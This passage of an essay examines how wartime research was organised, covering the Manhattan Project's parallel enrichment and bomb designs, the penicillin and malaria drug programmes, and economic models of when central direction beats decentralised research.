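The project overcame this difficulty partly through work it had turned down. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop thermal diffusion for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. In spring 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested using Abelson's slightly enriched uranium as feed for the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to bring a thermal diffusion plant into operation with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. By spring 1945 uranium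 was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant, which produced material fit for a bomb. Groves had the authority to combine the three processes within months, but he could do so only because Abelson had continued his work outside Groves's control.

### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

The bomb became the standard example of parallel approaches in the economics of research. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a RAND Corporation study, and in a 1961 article, Nelson asked how many rival projects a government should run.

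If each of *n* methods has a chance *p* of working, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five methods with a chance of 0.4 each, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) sets out Nelson's own example, a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 0.4 chance that tests reveal a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds several prototypes at once and finishes a good one if it has one. The table applies these assumptions to one to five prototypes, and the last column adds $1 million for each month the project takes.

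| Prototypes | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost ($m) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

A second prototype saves both time and money, because it often spares the Air Force an expensive poor design. From the third onwards, each extra prototype saves less time at a higher cost. If a month's delay costs $1 million, the best number is three, and five would be best only if it cost at least $4.8 million. Urgency therefore favours trying more approaches in parallel, but with diminishing returns.

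Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first turns out badly, and a third only when the second does, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. When delay does little harm, trying designs in sequence is better. Nelson thought that without time pressure it would be better to do more background research before starting development.

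The 0.92 depends heavily on the methods being independent. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all five rest on one shared assumption with a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that each method has an 80 per cent chance of working if it is true. Each method on its own still has a 40 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 50 per cent, because they all fail if the assumption is false. Adding fifty more methods that rest on the same assumption would not help.

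The routes to the bomb did share some assumptions. Both kinds of pile depended on a chain reaction in natural uranium, and every route depended on a critical mass small enough to produce and carry. The only protection against a false shared assumption is to test it directly. Fermi's pile tested the chain reaction for the plutonium routes, but there was no cheap test of the critical mass.

The formula can also understate the value of parallel work. It counts each method as a success or a failure. In 1944 none of the uranium enrichment methods was succeeding by itself, but they were useful together because one plant could further enrich the uranium that another had partly enriched.

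### The plutonium crisis

Los Alamos began work in 1943 with two main designs. In the gun design, an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. In the implosion design, explosives surround a plutonium core and squeeze it until it becomes critical. The gun took priority because it drew on long experience with ordinary guns. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, since a design that worked for plutonium would need only small changes for uranium. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist who had pressed for implosion when few colleagues took it seriously, pursued it as a backup with a small group.

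Plutonium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and each such spontaneous fission releases neutrons. If that happens while the gun is still bringing the two halves of the plutonium together, the chain reaction starts early and the bomb blows itself apart with little force. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its spontaneous fission rate was five times higher than that of earlier samples made in a cyclotron, because the reactor's much heavier dose of neutrons had turned some of the plutonium into an isotope that splits on its own more often. No gun could fire fast enough to compensate, and by July it was clear that the plutonium gun would never work.

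The project now had a design for a uranium bomb but not enough uranium, and it had no design that could use the plutonium on the way. The plutonium failure was also correlated across pile types. The heavy-water pile would have been no use even if it had survived, because its plutonium would have had the same defect.

Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in about two weeks. The uranium gun was nearly finished, so he could move many of its people to implosion. But he told Groves on 18 July that the measurements were new and might be wrong, and that the laboratory should stop work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let it resume within a month and lose no more than a month's time.

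Implosion was much harder. The core had to collapse with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had ever achieved, and many of the nuclear physicists were unfamiliar with the physics involved, which mostly concerned how materials flow under extreme pressure. The group's earlier work and suggestions by the mathematician John von Neumann in autumn 1943 gave the laboratory a starting point. It tried several overlapping methods at once for each sub-problem. In a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson around the end of 1944, Groves reported that hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring had been "dissipated by scientific difficulties", and he planned around the uranium gun, which he expected to be ready about 1 August 1945. The laboratory froze the implosion design around the end of February and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, producing an explosion equivalent to about 20,000 tons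 of TNT. The Army dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August without having tested one, and an implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

When its main method proved hopeless, the laboratory moved most of its staff to another within two weeks. This is the best evidence for direction in the project's history, because a university department could not have done the same. But it helped that the second method already existed, and that Oppenheimer had let people work on it when it seemed unlikely to succeed.

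He also did not impose the OSRD's secrecy between divisions, and he held a weekly colloquium for all staff members. Groves accepted it largely for morale. The scientists thought everyone needed to know how their piece fitted with the others, which is close to Polanyi's point about the puzzle.

Lenfle uses these events to correct Nelson, who imagined a manager starting several projects, learning more about each, and then picking the best. Lenfle finds this pattern in the Manhattan Project only until mid-1944. After that, its leaders combined competing methods, as with the uranium plants; moved people from one method to another, as at Los Alamos; and added thermal diffusion, which they had earlier rejected. Lenfle attributes this to unforeseeable uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things nobody has thought to list as risks. A manager facing it cannot identify all the options at the start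 and needs the freedom to change them.

Methods cannot always be combined. The separation plants all produced uranium with a little more uranium-235 in it, so one plant could use another's output without any change in how either worked. The gun and implosion bombs had almost nothing in common, so the project could only choose which to work on and how hard. Lenfle also holds that strong central management is essential, because somebody has to see all the methods at once and have the power to move resources between them.

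That is a reasonable reading, though Lenfle chose a famous success, and a single success cannot show that a project not managed that way would have failed. He also takes the case too far when he uses it as a model for projects whose goal nobody can define in advance. The Manhattan Project's leaders were deeply uncertain about methods, but their goal, a usable bomb in time for the war, hardly changed from 1942 to 1945.

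### Germany without a crash programme

Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, and by spring 1940 Germany had set aside a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute there for uranium research. In some ways it had started earlier than the United States. Yet according to Gosling, the Germans were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. He says that German scientists pursued fission research, but the government had little success in its attempts to form a coherent strategy.

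German physicists knew nearly the same physics as everyone else until about the end of 1939. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* lists which discoveries scientists published and which they withheld. The published ones included fission, the release of two or three neutrons each time, and the role of uranium-235. Werner Heisenberg worked out independently that a reactor was possible. But three findings that American and British scientists made in spring 1940 stayed secret: that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that it was possible to isolate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Szilard had been urging physicists since early 1939 to withhold their results, but he failed at first because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its evidence that fission releases neutrons. The secrecy became fairly complete only in 1940, just in time to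 cover the three findings.

It is hard to say how much the secrecy held the Germans back, since they could have found the same things themselves. The MAUD Committee assumed that its line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". But the German authorities did not judge a bomb to be worth the cost. The German army, which had taken charge of much of the uranium work, concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and passed the research back to civilian bodies.

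Until the summer of 1941 American officials thought much the same. Compton's first committee had estimated that a bomb could not be ready before 1945, and without the MAUD report the United States might well have gone on funding uranium research at a modest level. The German army was probably right about what Germany could do, since even the American project, with the world's largest economy behind it and no bombs falling on its factories, did not test a weapon until July 1945.

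British scientists had judged correctly that a bomb was feasible, but Britain lacked the resources to build the plants while it was fighting for survival, so it reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its people to join the project. The American plants needed so much copper for magnet windings that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Neither Britain nor Germany could easily have spared resources on that scale.

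The comparison covers only three countries, which differed in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of direction from that of money. It does count against the idea that direction produces results by itself. Germany was at war and had able physicists and a government quite willing to direct science, but it did not build a bomb. In the United States, direction became useful after scientists had made a convincing case that a bomb could be built, and no central body had told those scientists to look into it.

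The race with Germany was also largely imaginary. Frisch and Peierls argued in 1940 that Britain should start at once, because it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have a bomb. Their reasoning was sound given what they knew, and Groves used the same fear to justify skipping the pilot plants. In 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that the German effort was far behind. Work on the Allied bomb continued at the same speed, now with the aim of using it before the war ended. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the test in New Mexico.

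## Penicillin and antimalarial drugs

In nearly every American war before 1941, disease killed more servicemen than battle did. The OSRD's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research, had about a tenth of the weapons side's budget. Two of its most urgent problems were infected wounds and malaria. The committee, chaired by the University of Pennsylvania pharmacologist A. N. Richards, ran the penicillin and antimalarial programmes quite differently, but in both a large research effort went into drugs that came too late for the war.

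### Two routes to penicillin

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, reported in 1929 that the mould *Penicillium notatum* produced a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. He did not test whether it could cure an infected animal. In 1940 an Oxford team under Howard Florey, which included Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley, showed that the substance, penicillin, protected infected mice. The mould yielded so little penicillin that the first six patients got inadequate doses, as Short (2021) recounts in *Antibacterial Warfare*. British drug firms would not help, so in July 1941 Florey and Heatley went to the United States.

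They found help at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. At Oxford the mould grew only on the surface of its liquid nutrient, in stacks of ceramic vessels that Heatley had designed. The Peoria scientists grew it throughout the liquid in a tank, a method known as deep fermentation. They also improved the liquid, looked for more productive strains and found one in a Peoria market. Between 1941 and 1944 the yield rose from 4 units per millilitre to 900, according to Sampat (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Pharmaceuticals*. A typical patient needed about a million units, a measure of antibacterial strength.

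Florey also met Richards, who promised to do everything possible to speed up production. But Richards doubted that a mould could ever supply an army, so his committee also backed a second route, working out the structure of the penicillin molecule and building it from simple chemicals. According to Short, it did so because penicillin from the mould was very expensive and contained impurities that varied from batch to batch, and because biochemists on both sides of the Atlantic were confident that they could synthesise it. Their confidence had some basis, since chemists had already synthesised the sulfa drugs, the first effective treatments for many bacterial infections.

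The committee treated synthesis as a research problem and the mould as a production problem. It eventually chose nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture to work on synthesis. Several of the firms had already started, so they received unfunded contracts, which mainly settled patent rights and kept information flowing. The advisers who recommended this seem to have had two days to survey the field, judging by the dates of letters cited in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983).

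Richards's committee relied mostly on persuasion to get penicillin made. In late 1941 it brought together Bush, the Peoria scientists and four reluctant drug firms. The firms could not expect a strong patent on a known molecule, and they had to pay for their own work. Pfizer was well placed because it had been making citric acid by deep fermentation since 1923. The War Production Board, which controlled wartime industry, later took charge of building large plants and recruited about 20 firms, 13 of which built plants entirely at their own expense.

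Gross and Sampat report that American plants made about 425 million units in December 1943, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and close to 650 billion in June 1945. Monthly output rose from enough for about 425 patients to enough for 650,000. December 1943 is probably too late a date for the first figure. TIME's *Penicillin Production* (1944) put output in May 1944 at 100 billion units, 250 times that of a year earlier, which implies about 400 million in May 1943. Output had reached billions of units a week by October 1943, according to Short. On either dating, output grew about 1,500-fold in two years or less, and the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1.

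### Why synthesis failed

Some chemists had promised a synthetic penicillin within months, but they needed to know how the atoms in the molecule were joined, and in 1943 nobody did. Early formulae from Oxford left out sulphur, which penicillin contains, even though one of the group's own tests had suggested its presence. Late that year Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham proposed that the core of the molecule was a ring of four atoms called a beta-lactam. Chemists at the American firm Merck could not confirm this. The British and American moulds were making two slightly different penicillins, which made the question harder to settle. By January 1945 X-ray studies at Oxford had confirmed the ring structure.

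Even with the right structure, the ring was very hard to make because one of its bonds breaks easily. Carreira and Richter (2019), in *Synthesis of Penicillin V*, explain that this weakness also makes penicillin effective against bacteria. Merck got antibiotic activity from a synthetic mixture in January 1944, and an Oxford group did something similar two months later, but the yields were tiny. According to Organic Syntheses, more than a thousand chemists worked on the problem. The US government withdrew its support in December 1945.

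Gross and Sampat, drawing on Swann, add two organisational causes. British and American groups did not share enough information, and chemists had trouble getting enough penicillin to study. The shortage came partly from pursuing both routes at the same time, since chemists needed natural penicillin just when doctors were asking for all of it.

Backing synthesis in 1941 was sensible, because the mould was yielding almost nothing. The timing of the formal synthesis contracts is harder to defend, because they date from about December 1943, when output from the mould was already climbing fast.

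The synthetic programme may also have held back the natural one. A firm that built a fermentation plant needed years of sales to recover the cost, and a cheap synthetic drug would have made the plant worthless. The historian Peter Neushul, cited by Gross and Sampat, reports that fear of this slowed investment while the War Production Board was urging firms to build. Gross and Sampat say only that it "allegedly" did so, and nobody has measured the delay. It cannot have been very long, given how fast output grew. But the worry lasted well into the building programme. In April 1944 a trade newspaper was still telling readers that synthesis was not "just around corner", and in June TIME reported Florey's progress towards it.

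Nelson's formula leaves out this drawback of parallel approaches because it assumes that starting one project has no effect on how hard people work on another. That was roughly true of the uranium plants, because one government paid for all of them. Most of the penicillin plants belonged to private firms, which had to guess whether their own government was about to make the plants obsolete. The government could have removed the problem by paying for the plants itself or promising to buy their output whatever the chemists achieved.

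### After the war

The failed programme produced a monograph of more than a thousand pages, *The Chemistry of Penicillin*. Organic Syntheses describes it as an "ominous summary" of failed attempts, and it discouraged most chemists from pursuing the problem. John Sheehan, who had worked at Merck, took up the problem again at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1948. He could not get government money, so the drug firm Bristol Laboratories paid for the work. In 1957 he completed the first full synthesis of a penicillin.

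Fermentation was by then so cheap that nobody needed a synthetic copy of the natural drug, but a way to modify it was useful. Also in 1957, scientists at the British firm Beecham, working with Chain, found how to isolate the core of the penicillin molecule from the fermentation liquid. Chemists could then attach new side chains to the core, which led to ampicillin and amoxicillin, both significant improvements on the old penicillins. The mould made the core, which was the difficult part, and chemists added the side chains. Fermentation and synthesis, which had competed during the war, thus became stages of one process, as the uranium plants had.

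Swann argues that wartime knowledge "paved the way" for these drugs. This is plausible because the wartime chemists had established the structure, and both Chain and Sheehan had taken part in the wartime work. But it does not justify the programme as a response to the war, because the programme's benefits came more than ten years after the deadline.

### Rationing and antitrust

The committee was more useful in the natural programme, where it did some jobs that no single laboratory or firm could have done. At the end of 1942 the United States had enough penicillin for only about 100 patients. The firms agreed to hand over the whole supply to the committee, and a panel of specialists distributed it free to selected hospitals, whose doctors sent back detailed case reports in return. The panel eventually collected reports on more than 10,000 patients. If each firm had given its few doses to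 favoured doctors, nobody could have compared the scattered cases.

These trials were uncontrolled, and some taught doctors very little. After a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston in November 1942, doctors gave penicillin to 13 burned survivors, but the dose was too low and the patients were also taking a sulfa drug, so nobody could tell what effect the penicillin had. The Army got clearer results in 1943 at a hospital in Utah, from soldiers whose infected fractures had not responded to sulfa drugs. British doctors in Cairo found that giving penicillin weeks after a wound was far too late, and the Army moved its trials to forward hospitals.

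The committee's other job was to protect drug firms from prosecution under American antitrust law, which they risked by pooling their technical knowledge. It negotiated waivers, and on 7 December 1943 the chairman of the War Production Board signed an agreement that let firms collaborate on synthesis. Swann notes disagreement about whether this removed the legal risk at once or only in June 1944, and whether the risk had ever been serious. The firms evidently cared about it, because several raised it when Richards asked for their terms.

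### The malaria survey

The malaria programme began with a shortage of quinine, then the standard treatment. In March 1942 Japan seized Java, which supplied about 95 per cent of the world's quinine. The main alternative was atabrine, a synthetic drug that the German firm Bayer had introduced in 1932. Soldiers disliked it because it upset their stomachs and turned their skin yellow, and Japanese propaganda suggested that it made men impotent. American firms made it by a slightly different process from Bayer's, so nobody knew whether the drug itself or the process caused the side effects.

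The committee therefore studied atabrine while searching for a better drug. A central board set priorities, and in November 1943 it took its final form as the Board for the Coordination of Malarial Studies. It included Army and Navy representatives, who knew what was happening in the field.

The search for antimalarial drugs depended on private information, since drug firms held thousands of compounds and unpublished test results. In July 1942 the programme set up a survey office at Johns Hopkins University to collect both, but the firms held back until November, when they accepted terms that protected their commercial interests. A firm could submit a compound in confidence, and the office arranged tests and circulated the results that it was free to share. Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure than the firms did. The final survey covered compounds from over 100 firms and institutions.

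By the usual count, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, though *Pitfalls in a Discovery* (Coatney, 1962) gives about 16,000. They tested about 80 in people. They began with malaria in birds, usually trying each compound on two kinds of bird and two kinds of parasite. Promising drugs went on to toxicity tests in dogs and monkeys, and then to human volunteers, many of them prisoners, a practice today's rules would forbid.

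The bird tests were good at identifying drugs that suppressed an attack, but much worse at predicting which drugs would prevent or cure malaria in people. One class of compounds gave striking protection to birds and none to humans. Clinical trials were slow. James Shannon, who reported on them at a conference in July 1945, said that a rough assessment of one drug took about six patients and thirty days, while comparing two similar drugs took thirty patients and ninety days (minutes in the Board for the Coordination of Malarial Studies' *Bulletin on Malaria Research*, 1945). A radar designer could get a result from an afternoon's flight. Patients were also scarce and had to be rationed, a problem that people running pandemic drug trials faced again.

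The Board directed its chemists more closely than the OSRD directed most of its contractors. A steering committee assigned particular compounds to particular chemists and ranked the compounds by priority. The programme changed course repeatedly. At first it sought a substitute for quinine, then in 1943–44 concentrated on the few chemical families that had shown promise, and in the winter of 1944–45 turned to drugs that might cure the relapsing form of malaria. At the July conference an official thanked the contractors for their cooperation despite the "sudden shifts".

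### A mistake at the centre

The programme also lost time through a mistake that Coatney, who sat on the Board, recounts. Bayer had made a drug called sontochin before the war and passed the recipe to its American partner, the Winthrop Chemical Company. Tests for Winthrop in January 1941 showed that it worked against malaria in canaries, but the company kept the result to itself for almost two years. It sent the data to the survey office within a month of the firms' agreement in November 1942.

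Coatney wrote that he and his colleagues had "dropped the ball" on sontochin. In January 1943 a panel of the programme's pharmacologists agreed that the compound deserved more work. The chairman then misread its structure, mistook it for a member of a different chemical family and wrote that no more compounds of that kind were needed. Nobody corrected him. That May Jean Schneider, a French doctor in North Africa, gave the US Army 5,000 sontochin tablets and his records of patients he had treated in Tunis, but the tablets and records were separated in Washington. Chemists worked out the drug's structure in September, and in November the programme's leaders learned that it was already in their files.

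The chemist Kenneth Blanchard had suggested a closely related compound at an early meeting, but "no one was interested!" He did not persuade colleagues to have it made until 1943. The compound was chloroquine, which Bayer had made in 1934 and discarded as too toxic. The Americans found it more effective than sontochin and, in long-term tests on monkeys, far less toxic. The Board recommended it in December 1945, four months after Japan surrendered, and it became the leading malaria drug of the following decades.

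Ten months passed between the misreading and its discovery. A researcher with his own money could have followed up Blanchard's hunch at once, but Blanchard had to convince a panel. The survey office did get Winthrop to release data it had kept to itself. Without the office, American chemists would probably have learned about sontochin only from Schneider. Pooling made the information available to everybody, but one body also decided what to do with it, so a single careless letter could stop the work.

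### Atabrine in the field

The delay probably mattered little to the war. Even if chloroquine had arrived ten months sooner, it would have come only in early 1945, when atabrine was already working. Researchers had infected volunteers with malaria, given them different doses of atabrine and measured the level in their blood. They found that a large first dose quickly raised it to an effective level. The Australian medical officer Neil Hamilton Fairley showed that one tablet a day prevented malaria in volunteer troops, and the Australian Army made the daily tablet compulsory. In 1943 American researchers judged the drug safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his men to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

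The useful result for the war came from learning how to use atabrine, a drug that had been on sale for ten years. Shannon admitted in 1945 that its value "was not appreciated" at the outset. The search for a replacement was still a reasonable precaution, because in 1942 nobody could be sure that soldiers would take atabrine reliably.

### Who says it worked

Much of the evidence for these successes comes from participants or employees of the organisations concerned. Gross and Sampat take their figures for penicillin output, compounds tested and the fall in malaria from James Phinney Baxter, the OSRD's official historian. Their claim that military members of the Board made clinical testing "prompt and adequate" comes from Irvin Stewart, the OSRD's executive secretary. Coatney's description of the malaria effort as "the greatest concentration of scientific talent ever assembled" for a single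 medical problem is hard to check. His account of the sontochin blunder deserves more trust because it reflects badly on the Board he served on. The 1945 minutes also support part of it, as they record that Bayer had made chloroquine and dropped it.

The history of penicillin is also harder to judge because people in several countries wanted the credit. A University of Oxford case study describes how journalists and politicians, especially in Britain and the United States, turned the drug into a story about national inventiveness. The production figures are fairly reliable, since a 1944 TIME report gives figures of similar scale. It is much less certain how much of the increase came from coordination rather than from better moulds, patriotic firms and a military that would buy everything they made.

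Germany offers a rough comparison. Chemists at Hoechst began work on penicillin in 1942, but by the Normandy landings in June 1944 they could make only enough to dust on superficial wounds. Short thinks the main reason was Germany's long commitment to the sulfa drugs its own chemists had invented. A central body might have corrected this or made it worse.

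## A model of why urgency can favour central direction

We cannot separate the effect of direction from the effects of money, talent and fear using the wartime record. Economists can do so in a model by changing only who decides. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) does this for a very simple case. It concludes that people should decide for themselves when there is little urgency or a lot of private information, and that a planner does better when the problem is urgent and private information matters less.

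### Two firms and one job

A job is worth 1 to society, and either of two firms could do it. If both do it, the second adds nothing. Each firm knows its own cost but not the other's. In each period a firm can enter, which means paying its cost and doing the job, or wait to see whether the other enters. The game ends once at least one firm enters. A firm that enters alone earns more than its cost, and two firms that enter together each earn less than theirs, so each firm wants the job only if the other stays out.

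Left alone, both firms may enter at once, which is duplication, or both may wait, which is delay. But waiting is also useful, because it tends to give the job to the cheaper firm without anyone asking either firm its costs. A firm with a low cost has more to gain from the job, so it loses more by putting it off and enters sooner.

The planner in this model knows nothing about the firms' costs. It immediately picks one firm at random and forbids the other to enter. This prevents both duplication and delay, but when the costs differ, the planner picks the higher-cost firm half the time.

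### A worked example

Suppose each firm's cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. A firm that enters alone receives 1, and if both enter, each receives 0.

In the first period, a firm expects a low-cost rival to enter and a high-cost rival to wait. A firm that enters therefore has an even chance of being alone and an expected reward of 0.5. A low-cost firm gains 0.3 on average, more than it could get by waiting. A high-cost firm would lose 0.1, so it waits.

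If neither firm enters in the first period, each learns that the other has a high cost. From then on, each enters with probability *p* per period. This probability must leave the other firm indifferent between entering and waiting, since otherwise that firm would do one or the other for certain. A firm that enters is alone with probability 1 − *p*, so it breaks even when 1 − *p* = 0.6, which gives *p* = 0.4.

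The best possible outcome is that the cheaper firm does the job at once. The table shows how much society loses relative to that outcome for each combination of costs.

| Costs | Chance | Loss with the planner | Loss without direction, if any delay is fatal | Loss without direction, if delay is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 25% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One low, one high | 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
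| Both high | 25% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Expected loss | | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0875 |

When both costs are low, both firms enter and waste 0.2. When the costs differ, only the low-cost firm enters and nothing is wasted, while the planner wastes 0.4 half the time. When both costs are high, neither firm enters in the first period. If any delay is fatal, society loses the whole net value of the job, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If delay is free, at least one firm eventually enters, and the only possible waste comes from both entering. In any later period, exactly one firm enters with probability 0.48 and both with probability 0.16, so the game ends in duplication a quarter of the time, and the expected waste is a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15.

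Between these extremes lies the discount factor δ, the share of the job's net value that survives one period of delay. In each period after the first, two high-cost firms produce an expected gain of 0.48 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.16, and with probability 0.36 neither enters and they try again. The value of the waiting game is therefore 0.16 / (1 − 0.36δ), and it starts one period late, which multiplies it by δ. The expected loss without direction is

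0.05 + 0.25 × [0.4 − 0.16δ / (1 − 0.36δ)].

This equals the planner's 0.10 when 0.16δ / (1 − 0.36δ) = 0.2, which gives δ = 0.2 / 0.232, or about 0.86. The planner therefore does better than the firms, even though it knows nothing, if the job loses more than about 14 per cent of its value in each period of waiting, and worse if the job loses less.

A sponsor that adjusts only the rewards cannot reduce delay without increasing duplication. Suppose firms that enter together each receive 0.1 instead of nothing, as when two laboratories that finish at the same time share some of the credit. High-cost firms then enter with probability 0.44 instead of 0.4. Once the waiting game has begun, the average delay falls from 0.56 to 0.45 periods, but the chance of duplication rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

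### What tips the balance

Urgency in this model depends on the length of a period, the time one firm takes to find out whether the other has started. Suppose the job loses half its value every year. If the firms see each other's moves every month, δ is about 0.94 and they do better without the planner. If they see them only every three months, δ is about 0.84 and they do better with the planner. The same deadline can therefore favour either arrangement, depending on how openly people work. Wartime secrecy lengthened the period, which strengthened the case for central direction.

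The gap between the high and low costs determines how much private information matters. When each cost is equally likely, the planner's expected loss is a quarter of the gap. If any delay is fatal, the expected loss without direction is a quarter of the difference between the job's value and the gap, so the planner does better when the gap is less than half the job's value. In the example, the gap is 0.4 and the job's value is 1, so the planner does better. If the high cost is 0.8 instead of 0.6, the planner's loss rises to 0.15 and the firms' loss falls to 0.10, so the firms do better however urgent the job is. The planner chooses without knowing the firms' costs, and a wrong choice now wastes more. Society also loses little if two high-cost firms miss their chance, because a job that costs 0.8 is hardly worth doing.

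Urgency and private information are separate quantities in the model, but a real crisis may increase both. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, studied firms in ten rich countries, along with American plants, before and after the 2008 financial crisis. In the sectors the recession hit hardest, firms that had already delegated more power to their plant managers did better than centralised ones. They conclude that turbulence made local information more valuable, and that this outweighed the advantage a strong headquarters has in making tough decisions. This is only indirect evidence, since a recession differs from a deadline and running a plant differs from research, but it does mean that an emergency alone is not enough to conclude that the planner does better.

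The planner's speed matters just as much, and Bolton and Farrell's planner acts at once. In the example, this produces an expected net gain of 0.60. If the planner needs one period to decide, the gain falls to 0.60 × δ. The firms produce 0.55 even if any delay is fatal (δ = 0), and 0.6125 if delay is free (δ = 1). They do better than the late planner at both extremes and at every discount factor in between.

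Some wartime planners came close to the ideal. Bush could approve urgent requests on the spot, and Groves believed a wrong decision was better than none, which is the reasoning behind picking a firm at random. The Uranium Committee and the panel that overlooked sontochin were much slower. Whether a central body can act faster than researchers can sort themselves out depends on the particular body, however urgent the problem.

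Assuming that the planner doesn't know the firms' costs, on the other hand, favours the firms. A real planner can ask, as the OSRD did before it voted on a project. But asking takes time, and the answers may not be honest. In the example, a firm with a cost of 0.6 would still gain 0.4 if the planner chose it, so it has an incentive to claim that its cost is 0.2.

### From firms to laboratories

In research terms, the firms are laboratories and the job is a problem that needs solving. Entering means committing people and equipment. The private cost is how hard the problem would be for that laboratory, given its skills, instruments and hunches. Duplication means the same as before, and delay happens when a dull but necessary measurement goes unmade because every laboratory expects another to make it. The model supports the idea that a central body can be useful simply by announcing who will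 do what, even without special insight into the science.

That fits some wartime work quite well. The British radar establishment already understood beacons when it asked J. R. Whitehead for a batch of them, and it would have gained little by waiting to see which of its engineers was keenest.

The model fits discovery much less well, because it assumes everyone knows in advance what the job is, what it is worth and that whoever takes it on will succeed. The US government was roughly in that position by the end of 1942, when Groves was ordering plants. Before Frisch and Peierls did their calculation, no planner could have assigned the job because nobody had described it. Picking a laboratory quickly doesn't help if the hard part is working out what to ask, and economists model that stage differently. In *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021), for instance, a researcher chooses both a question and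 how much effort to put into it, and a more novel question carries more risk of failure for the same effort.

The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds, which makes a second entrant look less valuable than it is in real research. When an attempt may fail, work the model counts as duplication can be a sensible parallel approach, like the rival routes to the atomic bomb, and a planner who chose one laboratory and stopped the other would be making a mistake.

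In Bolton and Farrell's model, a firm's only private information is its own cost, but a scientist may also know something about where the answer lies. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) deals with this case. Only one of many possibilities is right, each person can test one of them, and each has a private clue, though some of the clues may come from the same hidden source. The planner sees all the clues and can send people to different places, whereas Bolton and Farrell's planner has only the power to give orders. The paper acknowledges that comparing its planner with individuals who follow their own clues therefore changes both information and authority at once. Isolating the contribution of authority would require comparing the planner with a team that agrees beforehand who will do what but doesn't share its clues, which the paper leaves for later work.

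Private information may also become easier to share. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI could write down local knowledge that until now only its holder could use, and could help people at the centre process far more of it. Both would weaken the case for autonomy. The argument is stronger for know-how that an AI system can record from someone's work than for information that researchers have to report, because researchers who want a particular decision can slant their answers.

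### If the researchers can talk

The two firms in Bolton and Farrell's model cannot communicate, so they learn only by watching each other. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) point this out in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* and study what happens when people can talk but have reasons to exaggerate.

In the model, a company has two divisions, and only a division's own manager knows its local conditions. Each division does best when its decision fits those conditions and matches the other division's decision. Its loss is the square of the first mismatch plus *k* times the square of the second, where *k* is the importance of matching. The managers can either report to a headquarters that makes both decisions, or talk to each other and then each decide for their own division. Nobody can check what a manager says, and lying carries no direct penalty. Each manager cares somewhat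 more about their own division than about the other.

Managers exaggerate under both arrangements. A manager with unusual conditions tells headquarters that they are even more unusual, because he expects headquarters to compromise. He also exaggerates to the other manager, to bring that manager's decision closer to his own. Suppose each manager puts a weight of 0.6 on his own division and 0.4 on the other. If matching is as important as fitting local conditions (*k* = 1), he would like headquarters to think his conditions about 12 per cent more extreme than they are, and the other manager to think them 26 per cent more extreme. If matching is ten times as important, the figures are 19 and 21 per cent. As matching becomes more important, managers exaggerate more to headquarters, because they expect it to give local conditions less weight, and less to each other, because they have more to lose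 from a mismatch.

The managers always tell headquarters more of the truth than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters has to rely on what it is told, whereas each manager knows his own conditions exactly. Alonso and colleagues prove that if neither manager puts a weight above 17/28 (about 0.61) on his own division, the managers do better deciding for themselves, however important coordination is. If coordination is unimportant enough, they do better however selfish they are. Headquarters does better only when coordination matters a good deal and the managers are fairly selfish. The differences can be tiny. With weights of 0.6 and *k* = 1, expected losses are less than half a per cent lower when the managers decide than when headquarters does.

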